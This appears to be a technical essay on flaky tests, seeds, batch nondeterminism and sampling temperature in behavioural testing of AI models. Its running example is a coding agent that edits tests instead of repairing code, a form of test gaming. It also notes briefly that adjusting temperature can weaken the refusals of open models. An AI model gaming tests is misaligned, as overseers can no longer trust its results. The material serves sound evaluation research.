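In one interview, a senior researcher called a test flaky even though its results varied because of a bug in the product. She was describing test failures that came and went because of memory problems, and the interviewers asked how her team discovered such flaky tests. She replied that they appear "when they are in the customer premises". After a customer complained, she had rerun the relevant test many times and reproduced the bug.

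### What a team loses by ignoring flaky tests

Haben and colleagues measured this loss at Chromium. They collected the results of 10,000 consecutive builds from March to December 2022, covering about 200,000 tests and 1.8 million failures. They trained a program on the first 8,000 builds to recognise flaky tests from the words in their source code. A call to a function named waitUntilDone, for instance, might be a hint. They then used the program to classify the failures in the last 2,000 builds.

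When the program labeled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time. But it also labeled 76% of the failures from real faults as flaky (1,768 of 2,320). Both figures can be true because real faults caused only about 1% of the failures. Labeling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time and would have missed every fault.

A better detector of flaky tests would solve only part of the problem. Of the 1,768 missed failures, 1,305 came from tests with no record of flakiness in the earlier builds, so these were mistakes. The other 463 came from tests that had been flaky. Even a perfect detector would have dismissed those failures, because a test can be flaky in one build and catch a real fault in the next.

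Over the whole period, 2,343 tests revealed a fault at least once, and 897 of them (38%) were flaky in some other build. Haben and colleagues describe this as more than a third of regression faults, but they counted tests, not faults. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds that failed, every test that revealed a fault was flaky at some other time. If Chromium had kept all such tests from blocking builds, these 1,766 builds, nearly three-quarters of the failures, would have passed.

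Haben and colleagues then trained the program on individual failures instead of whole tests, and the share of missed faults fell to 20%. Adding each test's running time and recent flakiness reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed faults back to 42%, probably because 45% of fault-revealing tests had been flaky at least once in the previous 35 builds. Past flakiness is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a test's failure.

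All of these results depend on the study's definition of a fault as a test that failed on every rerun. Over 64 builds, a bug that makes a test fail half the time will produce on average 32 passes, 31 results labelled flaky and one labelled a fault. The study therefore misses most intermittent faults, the kind most like a model's occasional bad behaviour, and in this respect underestimates the loss.

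The definition can also exaggerate the loss. If a badly written test fails at random half the time, it will fail six times in a row in about 156 of 10,000 builds, and the study will record a fault in each of those builds. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that some of their faults may be flaky tests that needed more reruns. Such tests would inflate the 38%, because they would almost certainly be flaky in other builds. The exact share is uncertain, but somebody who dismisses a failure because of the test's history can still miss a real fault.

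Apple's results look more encouraging. *Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple* (ICSE 2020) describes a service that scores each test by how often and how unpredictably its result changes between versions of the code. According to Haben and colleagues, Apple reduced flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of its fault detection.

This is consistent with the Chromium study. Apple wanted to rank its flaky tests and follow trends, which helps a team decide what to repair first. Haben and colleagues studied what would happen if a team dismissed failures based on a prediction. Ranking tests by their history can work well even if that history is little help in judging whether today's failure is real. Apple's loss figure may also leave out intermittent faults, if the company, like Chromium, confirmed faults by repeating the test.

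*The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* (Rahman and Rigby, 2018) compared test results with the number of crash reports from users for each build of Firefox.

| Test results for the build | Median crash reports, beta | Median crash reports, production |
|---|---|---|
| One or more failing tests | 508 | 291 |
| Flaky tests | 514 | 234 |
| Tests with a record of frequent failure | 585 | 780 |

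Builds in which every test passed had a median of two crash reports. The gap is so large that the tests are unlikely to explain all of it. Builds with more users get more crash reports, for example, and large changes may cause both test failures and crashes. The comparison between flaky and failing tests is more useful. Builds with flaky tests had similar numbers of crash reports to builds with failing tests. If flaky failures were all false alarms, those numbers should have been closer to the ones for builds without failures. This is only an association, but it is a reason not to ignore flaky results.

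Roseberry's figures for Microsoft Office show what a team gains and loses by dropping flaky tests. Of 1,278 automated test scenarios, 779 gave stable results. Dropping the rest would have cut the bug reports that engineers had to deal with from 331 to 220, but it would also have cut the product bugs they found and fixed from 120 to 99, a loss of 17.5%. In a later analysis, engineers fixed 69% of the bugs reported by reliable tests and only a third of those reported by unreliable tests. The unreliable tests still found far more bugs, because they produced 98% of the reports.

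### Quarantining prompts with mixed results

The test cases that sometimes pass and sometimes fail are often the most informative ones in a behavioural test suite, though a team may be tempted to drop them. In these borderline cases, p is well above 0 and well below 1, and results shift most easily with settings such as temperature.

Suppose a team has 100 test cases, runs each ten times and quarantines every case that both passes and fails. The chance that a case gives mixed results is 1 − (1 − p)^10 − p^10. The case counts below are invented.

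| Test cases | Failure rate (p) | Chance of mixed results | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0% | 70 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 65% | 7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 0 |

The quarantine lowers the suite's average failure rate from 7% to about 0.9%, although the model hasn't changed. It almost certainly removes the ten worst cases. A case that fails every time would stay, so the team would still see the most blatant problems, but it would miss the failures that happen only sometimes.

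In Gomez's experiment with coding agents, the pooled results from the eight models were mixed on all nine problems with faulty tests, so this quarantine rule would have removed every one. It would have left at most the nine problems with sound tests, on which agents hardly ever cheated.

### Keeping unreliable cases without letting them block

Roseberry recommends dividing tests into a gating suite, which can stop a change and so must be reliable, and a discovery suite, which is only for finding bugs. At Office, an automatic process checked the gating tests every day and moved any test with less than 95% reliability over the last seven builds into the discovery suite. The test kept running daily there, and the system recorded its failures as bugs. A background process also ran both suites 100 to 200 times per build during the week and reported each test's reliability.

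The change helped the engineers who submitted code. Before it, every set of tests they ran had at least one failure. By July 2016, the share with a failure had fallen to 60%, which was still high partly because some sets were large. Sets that failed contained 801 tests on average, compared with 85 for sets that passed.

This version of quarantine also works well for a behavioural suite. The team keeps running each mixed case several times on every new version of the model, and reports each case's failure rate by name. A single failure doesn't block a release, but somebody looks into any jump in the rate. Some Office teams watched for such jumps, and Google had a tool for finding the code change responsible.

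The jump is easy to see if the team keeps all the results. Suppose the agent's failure rate on one case rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the team raises an alert when at least six of 20 runs fail. The alert will go off 98% of the time after the change, compared with about 1% before it. Under the three-attempt retry rule, the same regression produces a fail verdict only 12.5% of the time, though that rule requires at most three runs instead of 20.

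A discovery suite only helps if somebody reads its results. Roseberry warns that unreliable tests need much more human analysis, and a team under pressure can neglect a report that doesn't block anything. If even a low rate of some behaviour is unacceptable, the case that tests for it should stay in the gating suite. Roseberry makes a similar exception for tests that guard against unacceptable bugs, but requires engineers to stabilise such a test before it blocks changes again.

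That requirement needs some care with a sampling model. A team could stabilise the test case by removing whatever in the scenario pressures the agent to edit the test, but the case would then no longer measure what it was written to measure. Either the agent has to improve, or the team has to base the gate on a measured failure rate instead of a single run.

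## Fixing the seed, and why greedy decoding can still vary

A team can try to make an unreliable test give the same result every time, instead of rerunning or quarantining it. When the variation comes from random numbers, this usually means fixing the seed. A fixed seed helps a developer find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't work well for measuring how often a model fails. With a hosted language model, it may not even make the output repeatable.

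### What a seed fixes

Most programs that need random numbers calculate them with a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so with a fixed seed, the test that failed only when a random byte was 0 would either always pass or always fail. A developer who knows a seed that makes the test fail can replay the failure, add logging, and check that a fix works.

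A seed does the same for a language model that samples its tokens. In the customer-support example, the seed determines which number the program draws, and so which action the agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal list what else must stay the same for an output to repeat: the model's weights, the full input text, the decoding procedure, and the hardware and software that do the arithmetic.

Agents are harder to replay because fixing the seed doesn't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. Even a trivial difference can matter. If a coding agent runs the project's tests and the output says they took 0.31 seconds in one run and 0.33 in the next, the model's input differs from then on, so its token probabilities may differ too. Hydari and Iqbal suggest replaying recorded tool outputs or running the agent against a snapshot of its environment. Often a saved transcript is enough, since it shows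 that the agent edited the test and what it did beforehand.

### Seeds and bounds in machine-learning tests

Machine-learning projects dealt with random test results long before anyone tested coding agents. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020), Dutta, Shi and colleagues searched 345 projects built on four frameworks, including PyTorch. They found 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests, across 20 projects. Randomness in the algorithm or its data caused 45 of the 75, a far larger share than in Luo and colleagues' Apache projects. Two more came from inconsistent seeds. A program may draw random numbers from several libraries, and fixing the seed of one does not fix the others.

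One of the tests trains a small model to play a game and requires an average score above 20. The training algorithm sometimes picks a move at random, so the score varies and occasionally falls too low. The most common fix in the study was to adjust a bound like this one.

The researchers also built a tool, FLASH, which runs a test with many seeds until the spread of results stabilizes, then reports the seeds that made it fail. It found 11 previously unknown flaky tests in the latest versions of the 20 projects, and developers confirmed 10 of them.

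A second tool, *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021), calculates where the bound should be. In one example, a test measured how far a program's random samples were from the correct distribution. The test required a distance below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. A bound of 0.15, the largest distance seen, could still have been exceeded in later runs, and a bound of 1.0 would have let real bugs through. FLEX fits a curve to the most extreme results, as hydrologists do for rare floods. From 100 runs, it estimated that 99.9% of distances would be below 0.2, and a check with a million samples supported the estimate. The project's developers accepted 0.2 as the new bound.

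FLEX proposed repairs for 28 of 35 flaky tests. It changed the bound in 19 of them and set the number of reruns in the other nine. In the remaining seven tests, the existing bound was looser than the one FLEX would have chosen.

The researchers objected to fixing the seed instead because the test would always use the same random values, which could hide a bug, and because a later change to the program or the generator could break the test for no good reason. Seed settings also change over a project's life. In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) examined these changes in 56 tests.

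A random test may not need a fixed seed if its bound is sensible. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, call a test theoretically flaky if it could both pass and fail, and practically flaky if it does both over several runs. They turned advice from a statistics textbook into checks of 17 properties and applied them to 59 statistical models. Fourteen of the properties were theoretically flaky, but the vast majority of the tests were stable in practice.

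FLEX assumes that the code under test is correct, so an extreme result means the bound is too tight. Nobody can assume this about an agent that edits tests. A single run also has no bound to widen, because the agent either changed the file or didn't. The nearest equivalent is a limit on the failure rate, such as one run in a hundred. If the agent keeps exceeding that limit and the team raises it to one in ten, the test will pass, but only because the team now accepts more tampering.

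### Reproducible and representative results

Suppose the coding agent with p = 0.1 is given the same prompt twice, and it leaves the test alone with seed 42 but edits it with seed 43. The team writes seed 42 into the test case's settings. If everything else stays fixed, the test case now passes every time. But the agent's failure rate is still 0.1, and a customer whose run uses seed 43 will get an edited test.

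Anybody can reproduce the result with seed 42, but it isn't representative of how the agent behaves across the runs that users will see. A hundred passes with seed 42 are one pass repeated a hundred times, so after the hundredth the team knows no more about p than it did after the first.

A pass is even weaker evidence if the team picked the seed because it passes. An agent that edits the test in nine runs out of ten still has a 65% chance of passing with at least one of ten seeds.

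A fixed seed also doesn't make it safe to compare one run before a change with one run after it. The seed fixes the random numbers, but the tokens also depend on the model's probabilities. In the customer-support example, a draw of 0.5 selects "look up the order" only if that action's segment extends past 0.5. If a new prompt shrinks the segment to 0.45, the same draw selects a different action, and the rest of the run follows from that action. The verdict can therefore change from pass to fail even if p stays the same.

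It is better to give every run a new seed and record it. The runs then show how often the agent fails, and a developer can use the recorded seed to replay any failure if the rest of the set-up is repeatable.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so there is no random draw for a seed to control. With exact arithmetic, the same prompt would always give the same text, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

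Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Horace He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

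The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, the server groups requests into a batch and processes them together on a GPU, a chip with many cores that work in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end, which changes the rounding slightly. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, and users can't see how many other requests are in the batch.

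A popular alternative explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this as part of their explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Horace He replies that the calculations behind a language model's output usually don't add results this way. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, he got the same result every time.

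Later evidence supports him. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text twice alone and then in a batch. The model's preferred token never changed between the two solo runs, but it sometimes changed in the batch.

A tiny change in the scores affects greedy decoding only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded such a case. In one set-up, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead of "know".

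Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 runs of each prompt, with different requests in the batch. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the first has probability

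P = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change d in the gap between the scores changes P by about P(1 − P) × d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001.

After one such flip, the two answers can diverge. For the coding agent, the tied tokens might begin the names of two files, the faulty program and the test, so a rounding error could determine which file the agent edits.

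### How often greedy outputs differ

He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's place of birth, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Flips are rare at any single token, but a longer answer is more likely to contain one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that moving a small model from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed 0.19% of its preferred tokens. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one flip. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) compared runs of three models that differed only in batch size. The first generated token differed in 2.1% of cases, and the twentieth differed in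 25%.

Khatri got those results with BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven, none of the generated tokens Khatri compared differed.

Yuan and colleagues found that precision had a similar effect. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, more than 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

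Verdicts changed as well as wording. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is less than three problems. On a benchmark of 500 problems, where the differences average out more, the standard deviation was only about 1 point. There is no such averaging in a single test case, so a near-tie can turn a pass into a fail.

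The studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues saw token probabilities vary more with small batches, Fu and colleagues saw them vary more with large ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend. The effect seems to depend on the software and the exact size of the calculation. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, texts of 512 tokens gave identical scores at all three batch sizes. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 left the scores unchanged, but batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the steps. A team that checks its server with prompts of only one length could wrongly conclude that it is deterministic.

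Rounding can also change the output when a model samples its tokens with a fixed seed. For example, a draw of 0.6369 selects "look up the order" if that action covers draws up to 0.6370, but it selects the next action if rounding lowers the boundary to 0.6368. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI lets users set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

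It is less clear whether rounding changes the failure rate of a model that samples. Yuan and colleagues also ran AIME'24 with sampling, 16 times per problem in each of six set-ups. In BF16, average accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points across the set-ups, which they attribute largely to limited precision. But each average is based on 480 graded answers, and with that many, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. Rounding may have changed which answers each set-up happened to sample without making correct ones more or less likely.

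### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With the rewritten software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

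Even with a framework's deterministic mode on, results can change with batch size. PyTorch's mode, which Khatri used, removes variation only between runs with the same batch size.

Another option is to calculate in FP32, which Yuan and colleagues say doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when using it.

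Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead. To make near-ties rarer, they added a penalty during training whenever the scores of the top two tokens were too close. Compared with ordinary training on the same school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced flips by 35% and the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points but prevented far fewer flips.

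The remaining flips happened at about the same score gaps as before, because training can't change the hardware's arithmetic. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, and all the trained models were small, with at most about half a billion parameters.

A further drawback for behavioural testing is that the penalty rewards the model for committing to whichever token it already ranks highest, right or wrong. A model that sometimes repairs the code and sometimes edits the test could become more consistent by editing the test more often. This method also changes the model's weights, so the team would be testing a different model from the one it started with. Batch-invariant software leaves the weights unchanged.

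### Arguments for and against forced determinism

He objects to the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm in an already probabilistic system, because that attitude lets engineers overlook real bugs. Repeatable inference makes debugging easier and helps with some comparisons between versions. Suppose a developer reorganises the harness in a way that shouldn't affect the agent. If every output is identical before and after, the change had no effect on those test cases. On an ordinary server, the outputs might differ anyway, and the developer couldn't tell why.

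This comparison is much less useful after a change meant to affect the agent, such as new instructions. Most outputs will change, and a different output doesn't show whether the failure rate went up or down.

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference should not be the default goal. They say that limiting a model to one output per prompt hides what else it might do. They report that deterministic tests underestimate the risk of rare harmful outputs, which appear only when testers sample many times and vary the prompts. They also point out that a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's safeguards once will work every time an attacker uses it.

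They would rather aim for what they call distributional reproducibility, in which individual outputs may differ but each kind of outcome keeps the same frequency. For the coding agent, this means two teams running the same test case many times should get about the same failure rate. They accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing.

Their objection holds for tests that use one output per prompt. A single greedy output can't reveal a failure rate of 0.1, and greedy decoding may fail at a different rate from the sampling that users get. But it is a weak objection to batch-invariant software, which doesn't require greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab used its fix in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from outputs it sampled itself. The software removes differences caused by other people's requests, but the model can still sample from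 its own distribution.

A team can therefore vary the seed across runs and still reproduce each failure. It might run the coding agent on batch-invariant software with 20 different seeds, recording every seed and tool output. At a failure probability of p = 0.1, it should expect about two failures, which it can replay exactly.

The recorded seeds are less useful for checking a repair. Suppose the developer rewords the agent's instructions and reruns only the two seeds that failed. The new wording changes the token probabilities, so the two reruns are in effect new draws. There is about an 81% chance that both will pass even if the rewording hasn't changed p. To find out whether it helped, the developer has to measure the failure rate again over a full set of runs.

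## How temperature changes the verdict

A failure rate measured over a full set of runs holds only for the temperature the team used. Temperature is a number by which the software divides every token's score before it turns the scores into probabilities. With the same model, a test case can fail nearly half the time at one temperature and never fail at another.

### The formula

If the temperature is T and token i has the score zᵢ, the program draws that token with probability

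P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum at the bottom covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the scores count as they are. A lower T widens the gaps between them, which gives the favourite more of the probability. A higher T narrows the gaps, and at a very high T all tokens become almost equally likely. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a request for greedy decoding.

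Suppose the coding agent reaches a point with only two possible next tokens. One leads it to repair the program and the other leads it to edit the test. If the edit token scores lower by a gap g, the formula reduces to

P(edit) = 1 / (1 + exp(g / T))

| Score of the edit token | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lower | 0 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 lower | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
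| 0.2 higher | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2 higher | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Greedy decoding shows only which option is more likely, so an agent that would edit the test in 12% of runs at T = 1 gets the same perfect record as one that would edit it in 45%. Raising the temperature moves the rate in every row towards one half, making minority behaviours more common and majority behaviours rarer. A team that lowers the temperature to make its agent safer will therefore make it less safe on any test case where the bad option is more likely.

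In the two-option case, halving the temperature squares the odds. An agent that edits the test with probability p = 0.1 at T = 1 has odds of 1 to 9 of doing so. At T = 0.5, the odds are 1 to 81, and p is about 0.012. If the team fails the agent when any of 20 runs contains an edit, the agent fails 88% of the time at T = 1 and 22% of the time at T = 0.5.

The same arithmetic works with more options. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the agent denies the request with probability 0.019. If that figure is for T = 1, the probability falls to about 0.0008 (one customer in 1,300) at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.078 (one in 13) at T = 2.

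### Why real outputs are less regular

An agent draws thousands of tokens in a run, and its failure rate need not follow the two-option curve.

Temperature can change the verdict partly because greedy decoding picks the most likely token, which may not belong to the most likely behaviour. Suppose the next token determines which of four sentences an agent writes. In three of them, each with probability 0.2 at T = 1, the agent says in different words that it will repair the program. In the fourth, with probability 0.4, it says it will edit the test. At T = 1 the agent therefore repairs the program in 60% of runs and edits the test in 40%. At T = 0.5 it edits the test in 57% of runs, and under greedy decoding it does so every time.

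Small probabilities also accumulate over a run. If an agent has 50 separate chances to start editing the test, each with probability 0.01 at T = 1, it will do so at least once in 39% of runs. At T = 0.5, if each chance is a choice between two tokens, that share falls to about 0.5%.

Once a model produces an unlikely token, the tokens that follow may no longer be unlikely. *Leak@$k$* (2025), a study of models trained to forget particular facts, shows this with a number the model was supposed to have forgotten. After the model produced the first digit, "1", it became much more confident in the next tokens, "3" and "years".

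High temperatures can also make a harmful behaviour less likely, because they make text less coherent. An agent that keeps sampling unlikely tokens may fail to edit the test simply because it can't write a valid command.

### Larsen's study of refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, has the most detailed measurements of temperature and safety verdicts. Larsen tested four open-weight models, small by current standards at 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests were plain, without the text that attackers add to get around a model's safeguards. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled each response as a refusal, a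 partial answer or full compliance.

A request "flips" if its responses don't all get the same label. The table shows the share of requests that flipped across the five runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
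| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Over all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. Some of those flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen used two labels instead of three, the share fell to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals. The lower figure is more useful for a team that worries only about full compliance.

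A flip rate measures how often repeated runs disagree, not how often the model fails. If a response is harmful with probability p, and there are only two labels, five runs disagree with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, which is 41% whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. More flips at a higher temperature therefore don't show that a model has become more harmful. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature were less coherent and so less likely to help with the request.

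*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that refusals weaken as temperature rises. This doesn't necessarily contradict Larsen's average, because the finding concerns prompts the model refuses under greedy decoding, where the failure rate starts at zero and can only go up. Larsen's average also includes prompts the model answers under greedy decoding, and the failure rate on those can go down. A model can also refuse less often without complying fully more often, if it gives more partial answers.

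Larsen found that, for each model, the requests it complied with more often had less stable labels. The rank correlation between compliance and stability ranged from −0.47 to −0.70 across models, where −1 would mean that stability always falls as compliance rises. Larsen concludes that models "waver" more on borderline requests.

Much of this correlation follows from how Larsen measures stability, which is the share of the 20 runs that got the most common label. A request refused 20 times has a stability of 1. If the model complies four times and refuses 16 times, stability is 0.8. Stability starts rising again only once compliance is the most common label, and compliance was the most common label for few requests in the study. The correlation would appear even if the model treated borderline requests the same way as others.

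Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 about copyrighted material, such as asking for a passage from a book. For 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs gave the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. Unstable verdicts were therefore concentrated among requests where it is debatable whether an answer does any harm, although sorting by keyword is crude.

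### What varied at temperature zero

Larsen also checked whether the five responses to each request at T = 0 were byte-for-byte identical. They were for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Larsen attributes the differences mainly to batch-related rounding.

Differences in the text usually didn't change the verdict. Qwen 2.5 gave varying text on 722 requests, and the labels disagreed on 72 of them, or 10%. On another nine requests, the grading model gave different labels to five identical texts.

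### The sample-size table

Larsen also asked how many runs a test needs, using only the Llama 3.1 responses and a larger Llama model as the grader. Larsen treated the most common label among a request's 20 runs as the "ground truth", then drew smaller samples from those runs and counted how often a sample's most common label matched it.

| Runs drawn | Agreement with the 20-run majority |
|---|---|
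| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100% |

Larsen did the same at each temperature separately, treating the majority result of five seeds as the truth. One run agreed with that majority 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. With three runs, agreement rose to 99.7% at T = 0 and 94.8% at T = 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures, and ten when combining several temperatures.

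The figures are high partly because many requests were easy. In this part of the study, 68% of requests got the same label in all 20 runs, so any sample of those runs would match the majority. For the other 32%, a single run differed from the majority nearly a quarter of the time.

Treating the majority result as the truth is a more serious problem. If a model refuses a request in 12 of 20 runs and answers it harmfully in eight, the table counts the request as refused, and a verdict based on one of the harmful answers counts as wrong. Using three runs instead of one raises the chance of the "correct" verdict from 60% to 66%, but anybody who wouldn't accept harmful answers 40% of the time would consider that verdict a missed failure. One of Larsen's examples comes close to this. A request for harmful instructions got eight full answers, nine partial answers and three refusals, so its most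 common label was "partial".

People who want a harmful answer can also keep asking, so a majority label is the wrong summary of a request that a model sometimes fully complies with. Across the four models, 454 combinations of request and model produced at least one full compliance in 20 runs. Larsen calculated the average number of attempts needed to get the first one for each combination, and the median was two.

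Agreement is 100% at 20 runs by construction, as Larsen points out, because the sample is then the same 20 runs that determine the right answer. Smaller samples have the same problem to a lesser degree, since ten runs are half of those 20 and three seeds are more than half of five. Samples of new runs would probably agree with the right answer less often.

Finally, the 20-run majority verdict combines equal numbers of runs at four temperatures, which no product does. The table is evidence that one run often misrepresents a variable test case. A team can't use it to work out how many runs are needed to detect a behaviour with p = 0.1, because the majority verdict is a pass in almost every such case.

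### Greedy scores compared with sampled ones

Larsen compared greedy runs with other greedy runs, so the 98.7% agreement shows only that greedy runs resemble each other. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling, using three small models and the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. For one example request, they drew 1,024 responses from each model and had a classifier estimate how likely each response was to be harmful. For all three models, the average was well above the score of the greedy response. Over the full set of requests, greedy decoding again made the models look safer than they were.

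They found the same with a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The training appeared to have worked when the model used greedy decoding, but sampled answers still contained facts it was meant to forget. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of such a leak was above 10%. The bound includes a margin for limited sampling, so the true probability may be below 10% for some of these questions.

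Greedy decoding can give an accurate average. Scholten and colleagues also tested methods for making a model forget facts about invented authors, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct text. For two of the methods, the greedy score matched the average over samples. The sampled answers still varied considerably around that average, so some revealed more than the greedy answer did.

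With a pass/fail grader and a single test case, the greedy result can't match the average over sampled outputs unless p, the probability of failure, is 0 or 1. Over a whole suite, the errors may cancel. If half the cases have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.9, greedy decoding will typically fail half of them, matching the average failure rate under sampling. In a safety suite, most cases have a low p, so nearly all the errors go in the same direction and greedy decoding underestimates the failure rate.

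### Whether larger models depend less on temperature

Larsen leaves open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more behave the same way. There is some evidence that they vary less, but it comes from exam questions, not harmful requests. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each model the same multiple-choice general-knowledge questions ten times at three temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times.

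| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

One possible explanation follows from the formula. If a larger model's top answer usually scores well above the next one, changing the temperature hardly affects its choice. With a gap of 8 between the two scores, the second answer has a probability of only 0.03% at T = 1.

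The small Llama model's average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6% between the lowest and highest temperatures, even though the model became inconsistent on many more questions. A test suite's average can therefore look steady while the verdicts on individual test cases become much less reliable.

These results don't transfer easily to an agent. The models in Pinhanez and colleagues' experiment had to produce a single letter, whereas an agent that works for an hour has many chances to sample an unusual token. A model can also answer factual questions consistently and still vary in how it responds to a borderline request.

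### Choosing the temperature for a test

A model should usually be tested at the temperature people will use, because the failure rate that matters for a release is the one users will experience. If customers run the coding agent at T = 1, evaluating it at T = 0.3 can miss almost all of its edits to the test. In the two-option case, an agent that edits the test with probability p = 0.1 at T = 1 would do so about once in 1,500 runs at T = 0.3.

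Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it at any temperature, and some will look for one that weakens its refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that changing settings such as temperature was a simple and effective way to disrupt the safety training of open models. A developer who releases a model's weights should therefore test a range of temperatures, rather than a single deployed setting, and judge the model by the worst result.

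A sweep of four temperatures with 20 runs at each takes 80 runs per test case. The results for each temperature also have to be kept separate, because an average can hide a high failure rate at one of them. If an agent edits the test in 40% of runs at T = 1 and never at the three lower settings, the pooled rate is 10%.

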